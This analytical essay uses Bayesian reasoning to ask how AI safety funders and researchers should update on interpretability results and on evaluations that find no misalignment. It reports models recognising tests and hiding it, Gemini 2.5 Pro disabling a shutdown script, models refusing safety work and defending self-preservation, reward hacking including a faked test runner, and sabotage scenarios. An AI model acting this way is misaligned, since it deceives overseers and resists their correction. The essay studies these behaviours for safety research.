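People can sometimes foresee where more thought would take them. Yudkowsky once remarked that after learning about some subjects, he realised that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* explains why this doesn't contradict his own rule. If nearly everything a person might learn would raise their confidence by a similar amount, their present confidence is too low and they should raise it now. One comment on the essay gives project planning as an example. People often forecast as if everything will go smoothly, even though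 they would say, if asked, that they expect some setback. They can allow more time before they know what the setback will be.

A supporter who says that any result will strengthen the case for an agenda may therefore have noticed that their current estimate is too low. If so, they should be able to say what they expect to learn and raise their confidence before the experiment.

Salow's proof doesn't cover pure reflection, which produces no new evidence in the ordinary sense, so he doesn't claim to have ruled out bias there. A supporter could decide to look only for arguments in an agenda's favour. But if they remember searching this way, finding a few such arguments should impress them no more than an ordinary prosecution case impresses a careful juror.

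### When the source may not be trustworthy

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, September 2026) studies people who doubt whether a source works as described. Someone who gets a text asking for money may worry if it appears to come from a relative, but suspect a scam if it appears to come from an acquaintance, because a real acquaintance would rarely send one. In the model, people put some weight on the official description of a source and the rest on another theory of how it produces its messages, then update in the ordinary way using this mixture.

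Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of good methods and 60 per cent of bad ones. An appraiser gives equal weight to these correct rates and to lower ones of 70 per cent for good methods and 30 per cent for bad ones. The appraiser starts out 50 per cent confident that a method is good.

| | After a pass | After a failure | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraiser trusts the description fully | 60% | 20% | 50% |
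| Appraiser half trusts it | 64% | 27% | 55% |

The second appraiser becomes more confident on average because they think passes are rarer than they are. This makes them too impressed by a pass and not worried enough by a failure. Noor and Yang give the similar example of a student whose adviser praises good and bad research freely. If the student suspects the adviser is less generous, the student will on average become too confident.

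They prove that, as long as mistrust never reverses the meaning of a message, drift takes one of three forms:

- If the source gives favourable messages more often than the person's other theory predicts, whether or not the claim is true, the person drifts towards the claim. If it gives them less often, the person drifts away from it.
- If the source is more accurate than the other theory predicts, people with strong opinions drift further in the direction they already favour.
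- If it is less accurate, strong opinions drift towards the middle.

The degree of trust affects the size of the drift but not its form. The second form may be the most relevant to disputes about agendas. Suppose a test gives the right answer nine times in ten, but people think there is an even chance that its results are no better than coin tosses. After a failure, a supporter who starts at 80 per cent confidence drops only to 63 per cent, whereas with full trust in the test they would drop to 31. Averaged over the possible results, the supporter's confidence rises to 83 per cent, while that of a critic who starts at 20 per cent falls to 17. Both update consistently, but each underreacts to unwelcome results because those results make the test look unreliable.

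These averages use the true frequencies of the results. Given their own beliefs, none of these people expects their confidence to drift. The half-trusting appraiser in the table thinks the method will pass the test 62.5 per cent of the time, rather than the true 75 per cent, and so expects to stay at 50 per cent on average. An outsider who knows the true frequencies can predict the rise, but if the appraiser learned them too, they would trust the official description and the drift would stop. A failure still lowers the appraiser's confidence in all of these examples.

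People may also distrust their own later judgement. Dorst recalls that in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate study at Harvard and at Oxford. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction about meaning that most at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no opinion, but once he had chosen a university, he could predict which view he would come to hold. A funder about to spend a year working alongside a research team may likewise expect to become more confident in its agenda.

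The funder doesn't have to adopt that future opinion now, because the reflection principle doesn't apply to people who expect to reason badly. But this exception gives them no reason to trust the opinion once they hold it. They should become more confident today if they expect to be persuaded by good evidence that they can already describe. If they expect the company to persuade them instead, they should discount their enthusiasm at the end of the year, whether the team's experiments have succeeded or failed.

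## How did interpretability teams respond to good and bad results?

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have published both failures and successes, and have explained what they decided to do next. We can use this record to check whether supporters of a real agenda ask for more of the same work whatever they find. The main teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both once aimed to reverse-engineer AI models completely, but had moved away from that aim by December 2026.

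### Taking a model apart

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and repeatedly computes new lists from old ones until it produces the next word. To reverse-engineer the model completely, researchers would have to identify the meaningful parts of this computation and explain how they combine to produce everything the model does. They could then look for deception in the computation without relying on the model's answers.

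Neurons, the units that produce individual numbers in these lists, are the natural parts to start with, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. In 2023 Anthropic described uninterpretable neurons as a "serious roadblock" to understanding language models, and reported a method that might get past it.

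The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rebuild each of a model's activations by adding together a few entries from a very large dictionary. Under this limit, training favours entries that each capture something specific. Researchers then read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and try to name the concept it stands for. Anthropic found that different models yielded largely the same entries, so lessons from one model might apply to others. This was encouraging evidence of tractability, and other teams took up the method.

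### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team was among those that invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. It was hard to tell how well the dictionaries worked, because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check them against. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with a task as hard as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already be useful for an easier one. They chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

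The simpler alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies every number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights to fit labelled examples. Because a probe can use every number, it may pick up accidental patterns in those examples. A detector that uses only a few dictionary entries is less able to do this, so the team predicted that it would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

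The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on new ones. A detector using one dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors using about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts, which was the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

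The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar kinds of prompt, these probes scored only about 0.002 points lower than probes trained on the original activations. On new kinds, they scored 0.048 points lower, or 0.039 after the extra training. The autoencoders were apparently discarding information that the probes needed.

Smith and colleagues found these results disheartening, but said they wouldn't have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had reported similar failures on other detection tasks, on removing knowledge from models and on steering their behaviour. No single failure was strong evidence, since nobody knew which tasks suited the method best. But the team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. Confidence should fall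 in this way when failures accumulate, even if each one is only weak evidence. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

The researchers could have blamed the test for the bad result, because in hindsight they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompt. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. But they also doubted how much success would show, writing that one good result might come from a carefully chosen task and that even several might not justify the resources the method requires.

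The team reduced its work on the method after the test failed, although its plan beforehand sounds a little like the complaint that both success and failure are counted in an agenda's favour. Under that plan, a success would show that the method was worth refining, and a failure would leave a benchmark for measuring better autoencoders. The team would have had the benchmark after a success too.

The method did have one clear use, which was exposing flaws in the data. One of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then realised that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removed this and other giveaways. Cleaning the data also helped the linear probes, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders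 Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could also uncover such patterns.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team had wanted sparse autoencoders to win. Several times they got a promising result, but the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a good simple method. Their negative conclusion is more believable because they looked for faults in their successes.

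The failures made one method look less tractable, and DeepMind's team moved its effort to other ways of interpreting the concepts in models' activations. It still considered interpreting them crucial, but it didn't argue that the failures made the problem more important.

### Giving up the aim as well as the method

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a larger change. The team, led by Neel Nanda, gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of powerful AI and using whatever method works.

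Their reasons included disappointment with the results of ambitious research, both their own and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors, which showed no sign of going away. Models also tend to compensate when researchers disable a component, so it is hard to work out what that component was doing.

Other reasons came from changes in AI. Newer models did things that were worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. They also increasingly acted as agents and reasoned at length before answering. Most existing interpretability techniques worked poorly on both kinds of behaviour.

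The team also thought it had measured its progress badly. During 2024 it had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of dictionary entries. But nobody knew how low the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful, so even a good score could do little to raise the researchers' confidence. After six months, they felt they had learned little about whether the approach would succeed.

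Their remedy was the proxy task, a task on today's models that has an objective result and stands in for a goal on future models. For example, a model is given a hidden goal, and researchers who don't know the goal try to discover it. The team suggests asking whether success at a task would make you think you had made progress towards the larger goal, and choosing another task if it wouldn't. By conservation of expected evidence, failure at a good proxy task must then make you think you are further from the larger goal than you had believed.

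The team sets time limits on exploratory work. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is no sign of progress. It recommends at most one extension, with its own deadline, and a review with someone from outside the project. If researchers can't find a proxy task by the end, they should take that as a bad sign.

Difficult, long-term ideas will often fail a two-week test even when they are good, so a failure should lower confidence in them only slightly. Dropping them can still make sense if there are other promising ideas to try. Nanda and his colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and say they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do.

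Their main example of the new approach was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. This was a success for working with activations, but another disappointment for sparse autoencoders, which did no better than this much simpler method. DeepMind's team said that a year earlier it would have predicted they would help.

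The team answered "Maybe?" to the question "Aren't you just giving up?" and agreed that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda, described the most ambitious vision for the field as "probably dead". The team argued that one more researcher would probably do more good on pragmatic work, but that reverse-engineering should remain one bet among several.

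The new programme is also much broader than the old one. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over its other task, it always complied. They didn't need to look at its activations. Nanda and his colleagues say their new approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability, which usually means explaining models from their internals. A funder shouldn't credit the old agenda with successes like this one.

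### The case for keeping the ambitious aim

Some critics replied that the pragmatic approach gives up the largest potential benefit of interpretability. The essay *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that fully understanding models could provide guarantees, for instance that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, while pragmatic work might only make existing safety strategies somewhat better. The failures of sparse autoencoders don't refute this argument about importance, since a large enough benefit can justify funding an unlikely project. But those failures made full understanding less likely without making its benefit any larger.

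A reader of DeepMind's post objected to judging research by its foreseeable effects. The reader wrote that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a ten-year deadline would have made things worse. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest, practical work. If the first reader is right that short projects reveal little about deep research, the success or failure of those projects is weak evidence about the ambitious aim.

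*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to the comparison with simpler methods because researchers who study a model's internals must do extra work and then compete with researchers who skip it. According to the essay, the projects that survive are those that improved a score, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. DeepMind would presumably reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, written in December 2025 in response to both camps, argues that each has noticed something important and missed something else.

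Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, came closest to treating bad news as a reason for more work. Sceptics sometimes say that nobody can explain advanced neural networks in a useful way. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called this "a call to action". Potts accepted that current approaches might fail but was optimistic about finding better ones. That is a good reason to look for new methods, but the possible failure of current methods does not make interpretability as a whole more promising.

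Potts, by contrast, counted the lack of safety successes against one of the main reasons for doing interpretability research. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as Potts could tell from public information, nobody had needed to study the model's internals. Potts wrote that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, that would have been convincing evidence of its value for safety. Potts admitted to having no safety success story and advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

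### Turning activations into words

The best news came from Anthropic in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, was also the first author of the 2025 study that found little use for sparse autoencoders.

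The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and rebuilds the activation from it. Researchers train the copies together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible, so the first copy has to put useful information into its descriptions. This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them in normal English, the team first trained both copies on summaries of text. The descriptions captured 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations after that stage, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

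The two copies might have developed a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly less accurate, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. So the team looked for faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

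The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They sampled 50 points from each of the model's responses and counted a response if the description of any point referred to a test. They counted two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. They counted more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned being tested.

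Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. When they made prompts more realistic, the measured rate of awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the measure isn't a reliable count. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its written reasoning.

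In another experiment, the team compared the tool with sparse autoencoders. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it did this. AI agents then had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the new tool could find the cause even without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help under any conditions. But the new tool didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits, and it added nothing when they could search only the early training documents, because searching already worked well.

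The tool's main weakness is that it makes things up. For example, it may correctly say a passage is about a Korean dynasty but name a historical source the passage never mentions. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. The researchers found broad themes more reliable than details, and gave more weight to statements that recurred at several points in a text. But they could test these rules only on statements about the text, because a reader can check those. Nobody knows whether the rules work equally well for statements about what the model is thinking. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the same worry, and adds that users can't trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it.

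The results are stronger evidence that the tool can suggest what to investigate than that it can monitor models on its own. In the Russian case, the team confirmed its suspicion by finding the faulty data. In another case, it checked the descriptions with a technique based on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, so the company hadn't abandoned them.

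This success made reading models' activations look more tractable. It also exposed a danger, since a model's hidden awareness that it is being tested makes reassuring test results less trustworthy. If an equally reliable tool had found no hidden awareness, the tests would have looked more trustworthy and the danger smaller.

In a companion post in December 2025, Google DeepMind had already listed the alternative to sparse autoencoders, models that explain activations in natural language, among the research directions it found exciting. A supporter who said then that sparse autoencoders had failed but better tools were possible could have named a specific kind, and researchers soon had evidence that it worked.

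### Were neurons readable after all?

In autumn 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published two posts arguing that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) identifies three parts to this case. Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each piece of text, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Goodfire also found that most neurons respond in one kind of context and for one reason, and that automatically written explanations could predict how neurons behave.

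Other researchers had reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's activity with neurons takes no more active parts than describing it with sparse autoencoders. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models mixed fewer meanings than neurons in ordinary models. The difference grew as the models used a smaller share of their experts for each piece of text. Neurons may therefore have become easier to read partly because companies changed how they build models. If so, Anthropic's 2023 roadblock could have been real at the time.

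testingthewaters praised Goodfire's work but wanted to know which texts the company had used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation isn't much use if it reveals no more than reading the prompt would. The essay proposes testing Goodfire's explanations on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to their models, whose designs are secret.

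Because the 2.9 per cent figure is an average, removing a mechanism that a model uses in only one passage in 100,000 would hardly change it. Safety researchers often care about such rare behaviour. The figure also shows only that a few neurons account for most of the model's performance on a given text. The claim that people can understand those neurons depends on Goodfire's other two findings.

If Goodfire is right, complete reverse-engineering is more tractable than it seemed in 2025. But the same result weakens the case for sparse autoencoders, the method people had hoped would achieve this, because researchers built them to work around neurons they couldn't interpret.

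### What changed at Anthropic

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had also changed direction. The team had long sought a complete account of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons came partly from the team's research and partly from events.

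| Reason for the change | Where it came from | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult | Interpretability research | Lower tractability for complete reverse-engineering |
| Translating activations into text proved workable | Interpretability research | Higher tractability for translation tools |
| Models can do more reasoning without writing it down | New models | Greater importance for reading activations |
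| AI systems attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions | Incidents | Greater importance for explaining misbehaviour |

Lindsey warned that monitoring models' written reasoning may stop working as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. After real incidents, Anthropic also needed to find out what had driven a model's decisions, which interpretability is well suited to do.

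These events made interpretability more urgent, but they aren't evidence that it works, because they would have happened even if the team had never published a paper. They also make other defences, including AI control, more valuable. The evidence that interpretability can help comes from research such as the Opus 4.6 audit, and Lindsey was cautious about it. Anthropic now uses monitors based on translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

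If a method's priority score is its importance multiplied by its tractability, rising importance can hide a research failure. Suppose complete reverse-engineering starts with an importance of 10 and a tractability of 0.2, for a score of 2. Disappointing research cuts its tractability to 0.1, but then events double its importance to 20, so its score is 2 again. A translation tool starts with the same importance and a tractability of 0.1, for a score of 1. Good results double its tractability, the same events double its importance, and its score rises to 4. The events doubled both scores, so only the research results explain why the translation tool overtook reverse-engineering.

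If less readable reasoning is a reason to study a model's activations more, then more readable reasoning should be a reason to study them less. Decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic roughly fit this pattern. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much they could learn from models' written reasoning. They stopped assuming that studying internals was more rigorous and recommended trying simpler methods first. In 2026, Anthropic saw written reasoning becoming less informative and put more weight on internals. The evidence of consistency would be stronger if one team had made both changes.

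Some of the later urgency was also foreseeable. DeepMind had warned in its companion post that changes in training could make written reasoning less useful for monitoring, and that future models might reason in numbers instead of words. It called finding a replacement a high priority. People who expected these changes should already have valued translation tools somewhat more in 2025, without waiting for the reasoning to become harder to read.

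### Did interpretability gain from both kinds of result?

DeepMind would have done more work on sparse autoencoders after a success, and it did less after the failures, so success and failure did not both count in their favour. Complete reverse-engineering also lost support at both companies. Effort moved to simpler probes, steering and translation tools, so usually one method lost support and another gained it. A team should behave this way when it can choose its next project after seeing a result.

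It is harder to say whether the whole field has received the right amount of effort. Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on that approach, and Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates 30 to 60 for a mixed group that includes pragmatic work. The first entry lists DeepMind's December 2025 post among its critiques, so reverse engineering still had about three times as many people as the mixed group after DeepMind's team had left it. These estimates don't show whether the failures of 2025 changed the total.

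The complaint about agendas applies more strongly to interpretability as a whole than to individual methods. If people count every failure against a particular method but every success in favour of interpretability, their confidence in the field can only rise. Someone who became more confident in interpretability because of the Opus 4.6 audit should have become less confident when sparse autoencoders failed, even if they expected a better method to follow.

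Later results can be checked against Potts's essay, which described in August 2025 what would be convincing: interpretability playing a meaningful part in dealing with a real problem like GPT-4o's flattery. Potts had no such case to report then. Nine months later, Anthropic's researchers described how natural language autoencoders had helped them trace Opus 4.6's language switching to faulty training data. This is close to what Potts had asked for, since answering in the wrong language is hardly a grave danger but is comparable to flattery in that respect. A funder who lowered their estimate of the field in 2025 could reasonably raise it again.

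## What should happen to a search for misaligned behaviour that finds none?

Some alignment researchers look for misbehaviour in AI models, for example by giving a model a chance to sabotage its work and watching what it does. Others try to produce misbehaviour in test models so they can study it. Supporters of this work can easily find a reason to ask for more money after any result. They can say the danger is real if researchers find misbehaviour, and if researchers find none (a null result), they can say the models may be hiding it, so someone needs to look harder.

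### What the original proposals promised

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) proposed training dangerous tendencies, such as deception, into models too weak to do harm, so that researchers could study those tendencies in isolation. Later that year, Hubinger and colleagues turned the idea into a research agenda in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). At the time there was almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried them most, in which an AI tricks the people training it. If they built a deceptive model themselves, they would know it was deceptive and could check which methods detected or removed the deception.

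In one planned experiment, researchers would tell a model to express hatred of its users while training it to be helpful and honest. A label would mark each conversation as training or real use. If the model behaved well in training and turned hostile when the label changed to real use, it would have kept a goal that its training was meant to remove. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with less and less prompting, and the amount they still needed to produce the failure would indicate how far it was from arising naturally.

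Hubinger and colleagues also said beforehand what failure would mean. If misaligned test models turned out to be hard to produce, alignment was probably easier than expected, and it mattered less for companies and governments to coordinate against the risk. If they were easy to produce, alignment problems were more common than expected. They summed this up by saying that we are safer whether the agenda succeeds or fails in uncovering risks. This means only that people decide better when they know the answer, which is Good's theorem, and not that both results count in the agenda's favour. By their own account, a null result makes the problem less important.

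Anthropic expected to produce models that passed even very hard tests, and wrote that this could mean either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. Suppose that before a test there is a 40 per cent chance that a model is safe, a 40 per cent chance that it is misaligned and will show it, and a 20 per cent chance that it is misaligned and will hide it. Good behaviour on the test rules out the second case. The chance that the model is safe then rises to 67 per cent. The chance that it is hiding misalignment also rises, from 20 to 33 per cent, but the total chance of misalignment falls from 60 to 33 per cent.

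So a null result can strengthen the case for a method that might detect a model hiding its misbehaviour. Anthropic hoped that interpretability would be that method. But finding misbehaviour would have weakened the same case, because it would have shown that this model wasn't hiding it.

### A search that finds nothing

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a model tends to sabotage research. The funder also thinks the search method is equally likely to be good or weak. A good method reveals an existing tendency 80 per cent of the time, and a weak one reveals it 20 per cent of the time. Neither gives false alarms.

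Of 100 such searches, 40 involve a model with the tendency. Of those 40, 20 use a good method, which reveals the tendency in 16 cases, and 20 use a weak one, which reveals it in 4. The remaining 80 of the 100 searches find nothing, although the model has the tendency in 20 of them. Of these 80, 34 use a good method.

| | Before the search | After a find | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
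| Chance that the tendency exists | 40% | 100% | 25% |
| Chance that the method is good | 50% | 80% | 42.5% |
| Chance that repeating the search would reveal the tendency | 20% | 68% | 8% |

A null result makes it less likely that the tendency exists and that the method is good. If discovering the tendency would do as much good as before, the priority of repeating the search falls by 60 per cent. Multiplying the updated probability that the tendency exists by the method's updated average chance of detecting it would understate the fall. This would give an 11 per cent chance of success next time, which is too high because if the tendency exists and the search missed it, the method is probably weak.

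A supporter may reply that the funder should pay for a better method. Suppose a new method is certain to be good. Its chance of revealing the tendency was 32 per cent before the search and is 20 per cent after the null result, a smaller fall than the old method's. Switching methods is therefore a sensible response to a null result, even though the case for searching at all has weakened.

Searches can also be useful for reassurance. Suppose a company will release the model only if the chance that it has the tendency is below 20 per cent. One null result lowers the chance to 25 per cent, and a second would lower it to about 18. The second search can therefore change the company's decision, which the first couldn't do alone. This is a good reason to search again after a null result, though the company could have foreseen it before the first search. The reason disappears if the first search finds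 the tendency, since the company then knows that it shouldn't release the model.

### Four models and no sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and made up the results of any commands the assistant ran. The assistant had to help change or monitor an AI model, sometimes a copy of itself. Some tasks seemed likely to provoke it, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. In every scenario it could sabotage the research by quietly doing a bad job.

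An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They concluded that this was "initial evidence against" the early Opus 4.5 having tendencies that would lead it to sabotage safety research. They warned that they had tried a limited set of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage only when very confident of escaping detection.

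That is the right direction for a null result, but the size of the change depends on how often the search would miss real sabotage. The team had no confirmed cases on which to tune the grader. Researchers could estimate the miss rate by using deliberately misaligned test models to plant known sabotage and counting how much of it the grader caught. In the worked example, the null result leaves a 25 per cent chance that the tendency exists. That chance would fall to 12 per cent if the planted cases showed that the method was good, or rise to 35 per cent if they showed that it was weak. A funder may learn more from such a check than from another search with the same unproven grader.

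Although the search found no sabotage, it did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, sometimes on the grounds that a model's wish to preserve itself was legitimate. One researcher saw Sonnet 4.5 refuse a simple text-formatting task because the text described the study's scenarios. These refusals are worth studying, and they slightly weaken the null result on sabotage, since a model that openly refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

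Souly and colleagues plan to test more scenarios and other forms of misbehaviour. A search can lose priority after finding nothing and still be worth funding, and an untested scenario loses less priority than one in which a search has just found nothing. This is a reply to critics who might see the plan as a request for more work after failing to find a problem.

### Trying to produce misalignment

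In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude models became broadly misaligned after learning reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and then behaved badly in tests unrelated to coding. Two later teams tried to reproduce this effect in models that anyone can download.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed Anthropic's method closely. They used the prompt to tell some models about the flaws, and trained others on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. Most of the models learned to cheat, but few became broadly misaligned. The highest average across six tests of misalignment was about 15 per cent, and most of that came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. In one version of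 the experiment, the largest model became significantly less misaligned.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let two models discover the flaws by trial and error. Both learned to cheat, and one often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. That model also found that it could replace the program that ran the tests with a fake that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six evaluations, except that one sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, which it had also done before training.

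| Study | Models | How they learned about the flaws | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Claude | Prompts or documents | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompts, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error | About zero |

Yudelson and Ivanov described their result as "~no evidence against" the idea that reward hacking will lead to misalignment in future. That would be fair if they had been very unlikely to find misalignment, but Anthropic had already reported a strong effect and Golechha and colleagues a weaker one. Yudelson and Ivanov had also designed their tasks so that models couldn't just memorise one trick, because they expected such training to affect behaviour more widely. They can fairly say that today's models are a poor guide to future ones, but then finding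 broad misalignment in today's models would also have been poor evidence.

They did take the result seriously as evidence about current models. They rejected the idea that these two models were incapable of becoming misaligned, because both did so when the team trained them to imitate bad examples. They thought that their training might have been too short or too narrow, and admitted that another of their explanations was "somewhat post-hoc". A funder who reads this should lose some confidence that reward hacking leads to broad misalignment. One reader commented that several private, unpublished attempts had also failed. If so, the funder's confidence was probably too high even before this study.

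The purpose of an experiment also affects what researchers should do after a null result. Golechha and colleagues wanted a misaligned model to study, so when the effect was weak, they tried larger models, harder tasks and different hints. This is reasonable when the goal is to produce such a model. But misalignment that appears only after many adjustments is weaker evidence about what ordinary training would do, and the number of adjustments is evidence that the problem doesn't arise easily. The team suggested that flaws harder to memorise might produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks had such flaws and produced none, although their training differed in other ways too. Researchers who hoped this change would work should now expect less from it.

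### When a model recognises the test

The usual objection to a null result is that a misaligned model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. There is good evidence that this can happen. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved more often. *AutoHoney* describes planting opportunities for sabotage in real software projects and giving models goals that conflicted with their instructions. Models that recognised the test usually misbehaved less, which also supports the objection, but some took the opportunities anyway.

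If a model may recognise the test, finding nothing is weaker evidence against the tendency, but it does not become evidence for it. In the worked example, suppose that a model with the tendency recognises the test half the time and then behaves well. A good method now reveals the tendency 40 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent. Finding nothing lowers the chance that the tendency exists from 40 to 33 per cent, rather than to the 25 per cent calculated without test recognition. If such a model always recognised the test, the chance would stay at 40 per cent.

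Good behaviour makes misalignment more likely only if misaligned models show the suspicious behaviour less often than aligned ones. An aligned model could, for example, carelessly delete a safety log in 5 per cent of tests, while a misaligned model trying to avoid suspicion did so in only 2 per cent. If the chance of misalignment was 40 per cent before a test, a clean result would then raise it to 41 per cent, and a deleted log would lower it to 21 per cent. Anyone who finds a clean record suspicious for this reason should therefore be relieved when a model deletes the log, but few people who distrust clean results would be.

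Signs that a model recognised the test are separate evidence and can change the conclusion. Suppose 60 per cent of misaligned models and 30 per cent of aligned ones recognise a test, and researchers can always tell when this happens. Suppose also that a model that recognises the test always behaves well, and that misaligned models that don't recognise it misbehave half the time.

| What the researchers see | How often they see it | Chance that the model is misaligned |
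|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 8% | 100% |
| Good behaviour without signs of recognition | 50% | 16% |
| Good behaviour with signs of recognition | 42% | 57% |

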